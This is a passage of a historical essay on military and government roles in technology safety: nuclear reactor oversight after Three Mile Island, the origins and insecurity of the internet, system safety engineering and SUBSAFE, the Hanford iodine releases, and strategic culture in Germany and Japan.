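Weinberg, who had helped to develop the Navy's water-cooled reactor, was by then director of Oak Ridge and one of the people best known for worrying about the safety of the larger reactors that followed it. He thought a containment building would almost certainly hold after an accident in a small reactor, but he could not be sure it would in a large one. He recalled in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman who supported nuclear power, told him that if he was so concerned about safety, it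 might be time for him to leave the field. Weinberg lost his post in 1973. Safety was probably not the only reason, because he had also fought Shaw over funding for the molten-salt reactor, Oak Ridge's preferred alternative to the breeder.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Rofer calls the cut in safety research the final straw, though critics had attacked the AEC's double role for years. The oil crisis also gave Congress a reason to reorganise energy research.

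### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started correctly, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the flow. About half the core melted. Rofer believes the research Shaw ended might have prevented this accident. More work on leaks might well have helped, but the AEC had worried mainly about a large pipe suddenly breaking. The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island failed because the operators turned it down.

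The operators on duty had all served in the nuclear Navy. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water, fill up. They cut the flow of water partly to avoid that, although an uncovered core was the greater danger. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made almost the same mistake after a similar valve stuck, but no one had made sure the crew in Pennsylvania knew about it.

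Nine months after the accident, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, set training standards and pass on warnings. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, and many of its staff had also worked for Rickover. They brought the Navy's insistence on formal procedures, tough examinations and bosses who answer personally for technical failures. INPO could not give orders as Rickover had, so it relied on embarrassment and financial pressure. Teams that included staff from other plants graded each plant, chief executives heard how their plants compared, and a poor grade could raise insurance premiums.

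American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in the early 2000s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC had also tightened its rules, and companies in newly competitive electricity markets lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, which also makes its judgements hard for the public to check. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid, unnoticed by INPO or the NRC, had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

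## Did the Pentagon design the internet, and is that why it was insecure?

The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for the internet's basic protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, and military needs shaped some of them. ARPA's first network was for sharing computers, though a popular story holds that the Pentagon built the internet to survive a nuclear war. The same story says the Pentagon gave no thought to hackers and left civilians to live with the result, but in the 1960s and 1970s few people worried about computer security as much as the armed forces did.

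### Three origins of packet switching

In the 1960s, a telephone call reserved a line from end to end until someone hung up. Someone using a remote computer types a few characters and then stops to think, so a reserved line would be idle most of the time. Packet switching lets many users share the line by cutting their data into small pieces.

Suppose a computer in Los Angeles sends 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, to a computer in Boston. If each packet has room for 900 bits of text plus an address and a sequence number, the message fills nine packets. The first five set off through Denver. Then the Denver switch fails, and the switches around it send the other four through Dallas. The Boston computer puts the packets in order, and if the fifth was lost in Denver, the Los Angeles computer sends it again.

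Paul Baran worked on this idea at RAND, a research organisation that served mainly the US Air Force, because he wanted communications that would survive a nuclear attack. In *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990), he explained that leaders who expected to lose contact with their missiles might fire them at the first warning. They could wait if they would still be able to give orders after an attack.

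In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations. With about three times the minimum of 323 links needed to connect them, nearly all the stations that survived even a very heavy attack could still reach one another, provided the switches looked for a new route whenever the old one failed. When Baran instead gave each pair of stations three fixed routes, slightly unreliable equipment was enough to cut many of them off.

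Willis Ware, then a manager at RAND, described the aim more narrowly. *Nuclear survivability* (Bellovin, 2005) quotes him as saying the work was meant to provide a one-way system for sending out the order to fire. That fits Baran's first proposal, which passed short messages between ordinary radio stations. Generals told Baran they needed to send much more, so he designed the larger network.

The Air Force never built Baran's network. AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance calls, insisted that it wouldn't work. The Air Force was ready to go ahead anyway, but the Pentagon had given such projects to its new Defense Communications Agency, which knew little about digital equipment. In 1966 Baran and a friend who worked on the Pentagon's communications budget decided that it would be better not to build the network at all than to build it badly.

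Donald Davies reached nearly the same design independently at Britain's civilian National Physical Laboratory. He wanted people at terminals to get quick answers from distant computers and hoped for a public network that businesses would use. Engineering explains packet switching better than military patronage does, since a British civilian and an American defence analyst both arrived at it.

ARPA had a third purpose, which was to let researchers at one site use a computer at another. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office, worried about buying the same expensive machines for one research site after another. Larry Roberts presented a design for the network at a conference in 1967, where one of Davies's colleagues described the British work and cited Baran's. The first node of the resulting network, ARPANET, went into the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969. According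 to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), researchers made little use of one another's computers, and email became the network's most popular application.

People who were there still disagree about whether nuclear war had anything to do with ARPANET. Press (2009), in *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability*, quotes a message from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, saying Roberts had confirmed that the purpose was to share resources. Steve Crocker led the group that wrote ARPANET's first protocols. Crocker (2019), in *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*, recalls that Stephen Lukasik, a former ARPA director, gave nuclear survivability as one of his reasons for funding the network. Both accounts can be true, because Lukasik became director when ARPANET was already running. His reasons help explain why the funding continued, but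 not why the network took the form it did. The original four-site network was vulnerable to attack, because Utah's only line ran to a research institute in California and losing that institute would have cut Utah off.

### Clark's list of goals

In 1973 Cerf and Robert Kahn began working out how to connect ARPANET to ARPA's experimental radio and satellite networks. Their answer became TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gets each packet to the right address. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at each end, where it puts the packets in order and resends any that go missing.

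David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT who helped to develop these protocols, explained the reasoning behind them in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988). The main aim was to connect networks that already existed. Below it came seven goals, in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways (the switches between networks) fail.
2. The internet supports several types of communication service.
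3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. It can account for the resources people use.

Clark attributed this order to the military setting. In a war, getting a message through matters more than knowing whom to charge for it. He thought a commercial network would have put accounting at the top of the list and survival at the bottom.

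The first goal explains why gateways keep no record of the conversations passing through them. Suppose a computer is sending a file of 50 packets and has confirmation that 30 have arrived when a gateway fails. The computer still has the count, so it can send packet 31 through any other gateway, which needs no record of the first 30. If the gateways had kept the count, they would have had to store copies in several places, and enough failures would still have destroyed every copy. Clark called keeping the count on the computer that needs it "fate-sharing", because the count is lost only if that computer is lost too.

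The same choice made the last goal, accountability, difficult to achieve. A telephone exchange records who called whom and for how long, so it can produce a bill. A gateway that treats every packet separately has no such record. Clark used "accountability" to mean measuring use, but an investigator tracing an attack would want many of the same records.

Fate-sharing also means trusting the computers at the edge of the network. In comments he added to his 1988 paper in 2013, Clark wrote that the design had no way of dealing with computers that misbehaved. He also found it odd that the paper never used the word "security". In about 2008, he put security first in a list of requirements for a future internet.

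The second goal led to a feature that civilians now use every day. TCP and IP were originally one protocol, which held back later data until it had replaced any missing packet. That works well for a file, but in a conversation a brief silence is better than a long pause. Military commanders wanted voice conferences, so the designers separated IP from TCP to let speech travel without resending lost packets. Many internet calls still work this way.

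Clark's ranking is persuasive, but he published it fifteen years after the first proposal. He writes that Cerf and Kahn's original paper treated accounting as important and did not especially emphasize independent packets. The priorities seem to have emerged as researchers built and tested the protocols, since no Pentagon contract set them out. CYCLADES, a French civilian network that Louis Pouzin began in 1972, also kept the network simple and left reliable delivery to the computers at the edge, and the designers of TCP/IP borrowed from it. Military needs were therefore one good reason to choose this design, but not the only one.

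David Reed, who also worked on the protocols, argues in *Survivability* (2003) that the military gained more from connecting its many networks than from making any one of them indestructible.

### How TCP/IP beat its rivals

The Pentagon had more direct power over who used the protocols. It made TCP/IP a military standard and required every computer on ARPANET to switch to it by 1 January 1983. Some sites were slow to prepare, so in 1982 the network's managers blocked the old protocol for short periods to show that they were serious.

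Later in 1983 the Pentagon began moving its operational sites to a separate network, MILNET. Of ARPANET's 113 nodes, 68 went to MILNET and 45 stayed on ARPANET for research. The two networks could still exchange email, but the armed forces could now restrict access to their own network without imposing the same rules on universities.

ARPA also paid programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, to build networking into their version of Unix, an operating system popular with researchers. Universities got the source code and could change it. Several of the programmers later helped found Sun Microsystems, whose workstations ran Berkeley's version of Unix. Janet Abbate writes in *Inventing the Internet* (1999) that the Pentagon set aside $20 million to help computer manufacturers adopt TCP/IP.

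Only ARPA's contractors could use ARPANET, so the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, paid for a network that any computer scientist could join. In the mid-1980s the NSF built a much larger network, NSFNET, and chose TCP/IP for it. By the NSF's count, the internet grew from 2,000 computers in 1985 to more than 2 million in 1993.

The official alternative was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that telephone companies, computer makers and governments had been negotiating since the late 1970s. European governments backed it, and so did the Pentagon, which announced in the late 1980s that it would move to OSI. From 1990 the US government required OSI in the networks it bought.

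OSI still lost to TCP/IP, which the Pentagon's early subsidies had entrenched too firmly for its later purchasing rules to dislodge. OSI's committees spent years on disputes such as whether the network or the computers should keep track of each connection, and the resulting products were late and expensive. TCP/IP came with Unix and already worked. It also became more useful as more people adopted it, an advantage that the National Research Council traces to the community ARPA had built by funding many groups and letting them publish. The federal government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

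### Did the military make it insecure?

Baran's network had the most explicitly military purpose and also the most security in its design, which is strong evidence that a military purpose did not have to produce an insecure network. He compared his design with the communications problems that army officers had listed in a survey, where security came up most often. In his final volume, Baran explained that the switches would encrypt messages automatically and treat all traffic as highly classified. In another volume he assumed that some people with security clearances would be spies, so he aimed to make stealing information too expensive to be worthwhile. Specialists in secrecy had not yet reviewed these plans, and nobody tested them in a working network.

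The Pentagon also knew early on that shared computers were a security risk. In 1967 it set up a group under Ware to study machines that served several users at once, some with clearances and some without. The Ware report of February 1970 concluded that existing technology could protect secrets if every user had a clearance and every terminal and line was physically secure, but not if the system was open to outsiders. ARPANET then had only a handful of sites.

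ARPA's researchers chose to leave security for later. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a journalist's history of cyber war, Lukasik showed Roberts an earlier warning by Ware. Roberts replied that demanding security at that stage would be like expecting the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. The story rests on memories several decades old, but it fits the way ARPA worked. The agency gave researchers a lot of freedom and hoped for something useful, whereas an operational command would have asked for security.

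The users were also few and mostly knew one another. Early experiments involved so few kinds of computer that the researchers could fix a faulty one themselves. This habit of trust came more from the size of the community than from who paid for it. Commercial and academic networks without ARPA's protocols had the same weakness. In December 1987 a student in Germany wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen and then mailed itself to everyone in the user's address files. It spread through BITNET, an academic network, and clogged IBM's internal network.

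Secrecy about encryption is a better reason to blame the government. Codes were largely a state monopoly, and American law made it a crime to reveal the government's methods. Baran published his eleven main volumes openly, but one of the two later reports that RAND classified dealt with cryptography. Cerf has recalled working on a secure version of the internet in the mid-1970s with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, but he could not share its technology with the university researchers working on the public protocols.

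Secrecy probably delayed encryption on the internet, but encryption might not have been standard in 1983 even without the secrecy. Encryption equipment was expensive, and two computers first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a public line, but it took years to turn this into a practical system for a large network.

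The government went on weakening civilian encryption in the 1990s. Its export rules limited the browsers that American companies sold abroad to 40-bit encryption keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. The government relaxed the rules in 2000.

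Businesses left other weaknesses in place because fixing them wasn't profitable. An internet provider can check that packets leaving a customer's computer carry that customer's return address, which makes it much harder to attack someone from a false address. Engineers were recommending this by 1998. But the provider pays for the checks while other networks get most of the benefit, so many providers didn't do it. Software companies had similar reasons to sell new features first and fix security holes later. TCP/IP made some of these problems harder to solve, but it didn't prevent providers from checking addresses or software companies from writing safer programs.

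### The Orange Book

The Pentagon's main attempt to get safer computers was a set of criteria that the NSA's computer security centre published in 1983. The Orange Book, as people called it after its cover, had seven ratings, from D, for systems that met none of the higher standards, to A1. A C2 system needed individual logins and a record of what users did. From B1 upwards, a system had to label information by its level of secrecy and enforce rules based on those labels. For A1, the manufacturer also had to give mathematical arguments that the design obeyed those rules.

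Under the best-known rules, users could not read anything above their clearance, and a program working with secret files could not write to unclassified ones. The second rule guarded against programs that looked harmless but copied secrets to a place where a spy could collect them.

In 1987 the accountant David Wilson and Clark, who also explained the internet's goals, argued that companies worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about leaks, unlike the military. A bank clerk may need to see a customer's balance but must not be able to change it. The military rules did little to prevent such changes. Taken strictly, they even let a junior user write to a secret file that he couldn't read.

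The NSA expected manufacturers to develop secure systems at their own expense, in return for sales to the government and later to companies. Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger's 1997 history, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, traces this effort from the Pentagon's worries about shared computers to the Orange Book and the later break-up of the field. It describes a turf war within the government and a clash between cryptographers and computer specialists. Evaluations could take years, by which time manufacturers had newer products to sell. The federal government told its agencies to use C2 systems by 1992, but many bought whatever suited them. Digital Equipment Corporation worked for most of the 1980s on a system meant to reach A1, then cancelled it in 1990 for lack of customers.

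COBOL had succeeded because the Pentagon could refuse to buy a computer without it and businesses wanted it too. The Orange Book had neither advantage. It also dealt mainly with single computers at a time when customers were connecting them. Microsoft's Windows NT won a C2 rating in 1995, but only for a machine with no network connection.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, less than three months after Clark presented his paper, a Cornell University graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. His father was the chief scientist at the NSA centre responsible for the Orange Book.

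Morris's worm broke into computers in several ways. A widely used mail program had a testing mode that let a stranger send commands instead of a message. Another program, which gave out information about users, set aside 512 bytes for each request without checking that the request would fit. The worm sent 536, and the extra bytes made the computer run Morris's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords and used them on neighbouring machines, some of which accepted each other's users without a password.

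When the worm reached a computer, it checked whether another copy was already there. Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he had it ignore the answer one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines were too busy to do anything else. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, but that figure began as a rough guess.

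The worm exploited flaws in programs on the attached computers, so a more secure version of TCP/IP might not have stopped it. ARPA's money did contribute to the problem, because it had helped put the same flawed Berkeley software on thousands of machines. MILNET's managers protected their network by cutting its links to ARPANET.

Programmers at Berkeley and MIT worked out how to stop the worm within about a day, but many administrators had disconnected their computers and so missed the emailed instructions. Within weeks DARPA (formerly ARPA) paid for a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the Computer Emergency Response Team. Its staff answered calls at any hour, asked manufacturers to repair flaws and sent out warnings, but unlike Rickover's inspectors they could not make anyone follow their advice. Other countries soon set up similar teams.

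## Did the armed forces invent modern safety engineering?

The Air Force had more power over the companies that built its missiles than DARPA's emergency team had over computer owners, because it could put safety requirements in their contracts. In the early 1960s it began to require system safety, which means looking for dangers in a system before building it. Engineers in the aircraft industry had proposed the idea in the 1940s, but the armed forces made it compulsory and paid for the methods.

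### Missiles had no pilots to blame

Aircraft makers had mostly learned from crashes, an approach that the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) calls "fly-fix-fly". In 1946 the engineers Amos Wood and William Stieglitz argued that manufacturers should design safety into aircraft from the start. Stieglitz wanted every company to have a safety group with the same standing as its aerodynamics group.

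Fly-fix-fly was a poor way to develop ballistic missiles, which were new, complicated and full of explosive fuel. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) reports that four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within eighteen months of entering service. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced many of the losses to design and management. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of one component, which left nobody responsible for how the components worked together.

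An accidental launch would have been far worse than an explosion in a silo. The *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) lists papers showing that by the summer of 1961 the Air Force was studying how to prevent one in its next missile, Minuteman. In 1962 Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal safety programme. The Pentagon extended the requirement to all the services in 1969 with a standard, MIL-STD-882, and still uses a revised version.

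In one case from the handbook, a safety engineer noticed that if a radar circuit in the PAVE LOW helicopter lost voltage, it would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. Under the version of the standard in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), engineers would rate this hazard "catastrophic" because it could kill someone. If they expected the fault to occur at some point in a helicopter's life, the risk would be "high". They should first try to design the hazard out. A warning light is a worse remedy, and telling pilots to be careful is the worst. An official of suitable rank has to accept the remaining risk in writing before anyone flies the helicopter.

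The standard treats safety as one priority among several. According to the handbook, safety "competes with other disciplines; it does not override them". An official may accept a high risk if the mission seems to need it.

It is hard to say how many accidents system safety has prevented. Up to 1981, the Navy's F-4 fighter had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours, while the F-14 had 5.77. The F-14 had a formal safety programme and the F-4 did not, but the F-14 was also a newer aircraft from a different company, and according to the handbook the comparison proves nothing. The contractor's part of the safety programme was at least cheap, at about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft.

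### Two ways to look for a failure

The older of the two main methods is failure modes and effects analysis. The American armed forces issued a procedure for it in 1949. An analyst lists the ways each part could fail and works out what each failure would do to the whole system. A valve, for example, might stick open, stick shut or leak. The method is thorough, but it considers one failure at a time and can miss combinations of failures.

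A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. Ericson (1999) credits the method to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories, who developed it in about 1961 to study the Minuteman missile's launch controls. Boeing then applied it to the entire missile.

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps. Either pump can cool it, and both run on the same electricity supply. The disaster at the top of the tree is "no emergency water". It has two causes, joined by an OR gate: both pumps break down, or the supply fails. Each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the supply fails once in every 1,000.

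- Both pumps fail (AND): 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- No water (OR): 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, or about once in 900 times

Adding the two probabilities double-counts the rare cases where both causes occur, but the error here is tiny. A third pump would lower the total only to about 0.0010, because the electricity supply causes most of the risk. A second, independent supply would lower it to about 0.0001. Engineers can therefore use the tree to choose a second supply over a third pump.

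The calculated risk will be too low if the analyst leaves out a cause of failure. For example, if a technician mis-sets both pumps once in every 1,000 times and the analyst omits this, the true risk with two supplies is about eleven times the calculated one. When a single mistake disables equipment that was supposed to be independent, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

### From Minuteman to the reactor study

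The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) badly needed a method like this. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 AEC study which found that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. Experts guessed that the odds were about one in a million per reactor each year. General Electric later put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this "nonsense", and other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Such tiny figures leave out single faults that disable several parts at once, like the manufacturing defect that had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

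In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to use fault trees to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Its leaders hoped he would reassure the public. His team, which grew to nearly 60 people, estimated in a 1974 draft that each reactor had a one in 17,000 chance of a serious accident per year. At that rate, the 1,000 reactors the AEC expected the country to build would together have a serious accident about every 17 years. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures of several components from a single cause, rather than from the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

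Critics attacked the 1975 final report for poor data and for comparing its uncertain figures with well-known risks such as air crashes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for parts of the study in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island confirmed the study's warnings about small leaks and human error, and its reputation recovered. Regulators and power companies now use its method routinely.

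The military contributed fault trees, but not all the ideas behind modern safety engineering. Fault trees themselves grew out of decision trees, which business scholars had helped to develop, and in 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactors by the probability and consequences of a range of accidents. Leveson also points out that airlines, chemical companies and nuclear plants had their own ways of staying safe, mainly changing designs slowly and learning from experience. Missile builders could not wait for experience, and neither could NASA, which modelled much of its safety programme on the Air Force's after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

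Leveson thinks engineers now rely too heavily on methods from the age of valves and relays. When NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, every component had worked as specified, but the software wrongly shut down the descent engines in response to signals from the landing legs. A fault tree built from component failures is unlikely to include an accident like this, in which no component failed.

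### What the Navy did after the *Thresher*

The submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing 129 people. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's view of what happened. A pipe joint probably burst in the engine room, and the salt water that leaked in shorted the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice apparently blocked the air pipes.

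The Navy sent the *Thresher* to sea despite a warning about its silver-brazed joints. At the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 joints with ultrasound, on condition that this did not delay the work. About 14 per cent of those tested were substandard. At that rate, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

Within two months the Navy had set up SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow aim of keeping water out of a submarine and getting it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes, including Rickover's Naval Reactors, deal with missiles, fires and reactors. Every part that matters to SUBSAFE's aim needs what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed record of a weld and its test results. A part without that evidence fails certification, however skilled the welder. The same rule applies whenever a shipyard opens up a certified part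 for repair.

Three separate offices must agree before a submarine sails without restrictions. A programme manager handles cost and schedule, a technical authority controls the requirements, and a safety office audits the work. This stops a manager under pressure to deliver on time from waiving a test, roughly as happened with the *Thresher*'s joints.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. The only one it has lost since is the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. Clarke Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine was lost in the programme's first fifty years. Most of the earlier losses involved much older and cruder boats, so SUBSAFE cannot account for the whole improvement.

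Success made people less careful. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy gave its safety office more independence. It also makes staff listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

### Perrow, his opponents and the bomb

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in some technologies. These are systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each makes the system more complicated.

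Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate, lists the practices they credited for the low accident rates, including backup systems, constant training, learning from near misses, and letting the people closest to a danger act on it.

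In *The limits of safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. This should have been an easy case for the Berkeley school, since Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and missiles, had plenty of money, strict discipline and several backups for everything. No weapon had ever gone off by accident. But Sagan found records of a long series of close calls in formerly secret archives.

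In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The alarm he set off was wired wrongly at a base in Wisconsin, so pilots there ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In Montana that same week, crews rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service improvised ways around some of the safeguards against unauthorised launch, even though Bell had just invented the fault tree for that missile.

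Backup systems could also create danger. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there to check on the early-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether silence from the radar meant an attack or a broken cable. If the aircraft had hit the radar station, or if one of its bombs had exploded, the silence would have looked very much like an attack.

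Sagan found that the command often learned little from such events. Its officers were intensely loyal, which helped discipline but gave them a reason to protect their unit's reputation. They blamed individuals in their reports or left incidents out. Secrecy kept the evidence from outsiders who might have asked harder questions.

Defenders of the Berkeley view can reply that the officer did stop the fighters, so the system worked. Sagan thought these outcomes depended too much on luck and individual good sense. Counting accidents can't settle the dispute, because the accident that would prove Perrow right has not happened, and few people might survive it. Still, the close calls are evidence against the claim that discipline and backups are enough. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools, partly for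 confusing reliability with safety. A missile that launches every time it receives a signal is perfectly reliable, but it is unsafe if the signal can be false.

### Hanford and the people downwind

The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, harmed people living nearby largely through its routine operation. To extract plutonium, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131 through the chimneys. The iodine falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink it. Its radioactivity halves every eight days, so the simplest precaution is to store the fuel for a few months before dissolving it.

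During the war, nobody at Hanford wanted to wait for the iodine-131 in irradiated fuel to decay before dissolving it. The anti-nuclear group WISE reported an early reconstruction that put the plant's iodine-131 releases between 1944 and 1947 at 450,000 curies, including 340,000 in 1945. By 1949 the plant usually stored fuel for 90 to 100 days, but that December it deliberately dissolved some after only 16 days, in an experiment known as the Green Run. According to ACHRE, a presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments, American intelligence needed a strong source to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Each ton of the 16-day fuel contained about 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel stored for 90 days.

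Nobody told the people living downwind, and the Green Run stayed secret until 1986. It had an intelligence purpose, but Mark Goodman, who studied these releases for the committee, found other cases where officials kept information secret mainly to avoid alarming the public. The AEC's insurance branch had a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the agency from lawsuits.

The number of people who fell ill is uncertain. A study that Congress ordered found no link between Hanford's iodine and thyroid disease, as Gizmodo notes. The Green Run also took place in winter, when few cows were grazing. But in 2005 a jury awarded damages to two residents with thyroid cancer.

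Hanford's operators knew something about safety engineering. Douglas United Nuclear, a later contractor, was among the first to use fault trees on reactors. But the iodine came out of the chimney because of decisions about how long to store the fuel, and no equipment had to fail for that to happen.

### Why the same armed forces were careful and careless

Urgency alone does not explain the difference between these programmes, because Rickover was in as much of a hurry to launch the *Nautilus* as anyone at Hanford. Secrecy does not explain it either, since Naval Reactors is also secretive. The danger to a service's own people is not enough to explain it, because the Soviet navy lost sailors to reactor accidents for decades.

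The best explanation is that safety depended on who got hurt and who could stop the work. The Navy could not hide the loss of the *Thresher*, which killed its own men and shipyard staff. It then gave named officials the power to keep a submarine in port, and changed the requirements slowly enough for everyone to learn them. The Atlas explosions destroyed missiles that the Air Force had paid for. At Hanford, the people at risk were outsiders who could not complain because they did not know about the danger, and the officials who decided on the releases also decided what to publish. Secrecy does the most damage when it hides harm from the only people with a reason to object. Civilian control is not enough to prevent this, since the AEC, a civilian agency, already owned Hanford by 1949.

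The military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, has included protecting the public from accidents since 1969, but the Pentagon did not add civilian harm in war until September 2023. The earlier provision did not cover civilians killed by a weapon in battle because those deaths do not result from a malfunction. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the addition, which was meant to make designers consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch.

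The change came from a wider plan that also created a centre for protecting civilians. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the centre's staff from 40 to nine and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, according to The Intercept (2026). The department's inspector general found in 2026 that the Pentagon now lacked many of the people and tools it needed to follow its own policy, the law and security site Just Security reported. The Navy, whose own sailors serve aboard every submarine it certifies, has kept SUBSAFE going for more than sixty years, but the civilians the centre was meant to protect have no comparable place in the Pentagon.

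## Does national culture explain which countries militarise technology?

The American and Soviet navies used the same kind of reactor but had very different safety records. One possible explanation is national character. Political scientists have a more careful version of this idea called strategic culture, meaning a nation's or an army's lasting beliefs about war and force. Strategic culture partly explains how armed forces use a technology they already have, and why some people refuse military money. It is much worse at explaining which technologies a country develops for its armed forces.

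### The case for culture

In the 1970s, sensors, computers and guided missiles began to let armies find and hit targets far behind the front. Soviet theorists were the first to describe this as a revolution in warfare, before their own army had much of the equipment. The United States developed the weapons for about a decade without changing its ideas about how to fight. Israel was the first to use them in battle, in Lebanon in 1982, but the last of the three to work out a theory. In *The Culture of Military Innovation*, Adamsky attributes these different sequences to habits of thought. In his account, Soviet officers looked for general laws, Americans split a problem into parts that engineers could solve, and Israelis improvised.

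Germany and Japan are even stronger evidence for culture, because both limited their military power despite strong reasons to expand it. In *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan*, a chapter in a 1996 book edited by the political scientist Peter Katzenstein, Berger points out that by the 1960s both countries could afford much more military power than they had. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, both also had reason to doubt that Washington would risk a nuclear war to protect them. Japanese officials privately reviewed the possibility of building a nuclear weapon, but neither country built one. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, leaders in both countries thought it vital to send at least a small force, in case Americans grew tired of defending allies who sent no troops. Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands sent forces to the Gulf, but public opposition prevented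 Germany and Japan from doing so.

Berger attributes German and Japanese antimilitarism to what happened after 1945 rather than to national character, since both countries had been thoroughly militarist before then. Defeat discredited their armies. The American occupiers and the new democratic politicians, on the right as well as the left, then wrote limits on armed force into constitutions and laws. Many of these limits began as bargains between parties that disagreed about rearming, but later generations came to regard them as obviously right.

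West Germany and Japan even drew opposite lessons from similar problems. A small professional army had helped bring Hitler to power, so West Germany introduced conscription and tried to make soldiers part of ordinary society. Japan's militarists had commanded a mass army with deep roots in society, so its politicians kept the new forces small and isolated and never seriously considered conscription. The military situation of the 1950s alone seems unlikely to explain this difference.

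### What would count against it

Cultural explanations are easy to invent afterwards. If a country buys bombers, someone can always attribute the purchase to a warlike culture and cite the bombers as proof of that culture. Berger tries to avoid this by comparing what governments do over several decades with what people say in opinion polls, parliamentary debates and newspapers. He expected change to be "glacial" unless there was a severe shock, such as an attack on German or Japanese cities. He also argued that a sharp break with tradition should provoke demonstrations, political confrontations or a change of government, and that if it doesn't, the supposed link between culture and policy is false.

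National culture is also a poor explanation if very different countries choose the same technology, or if people in one country make opposite choices at about the same time.

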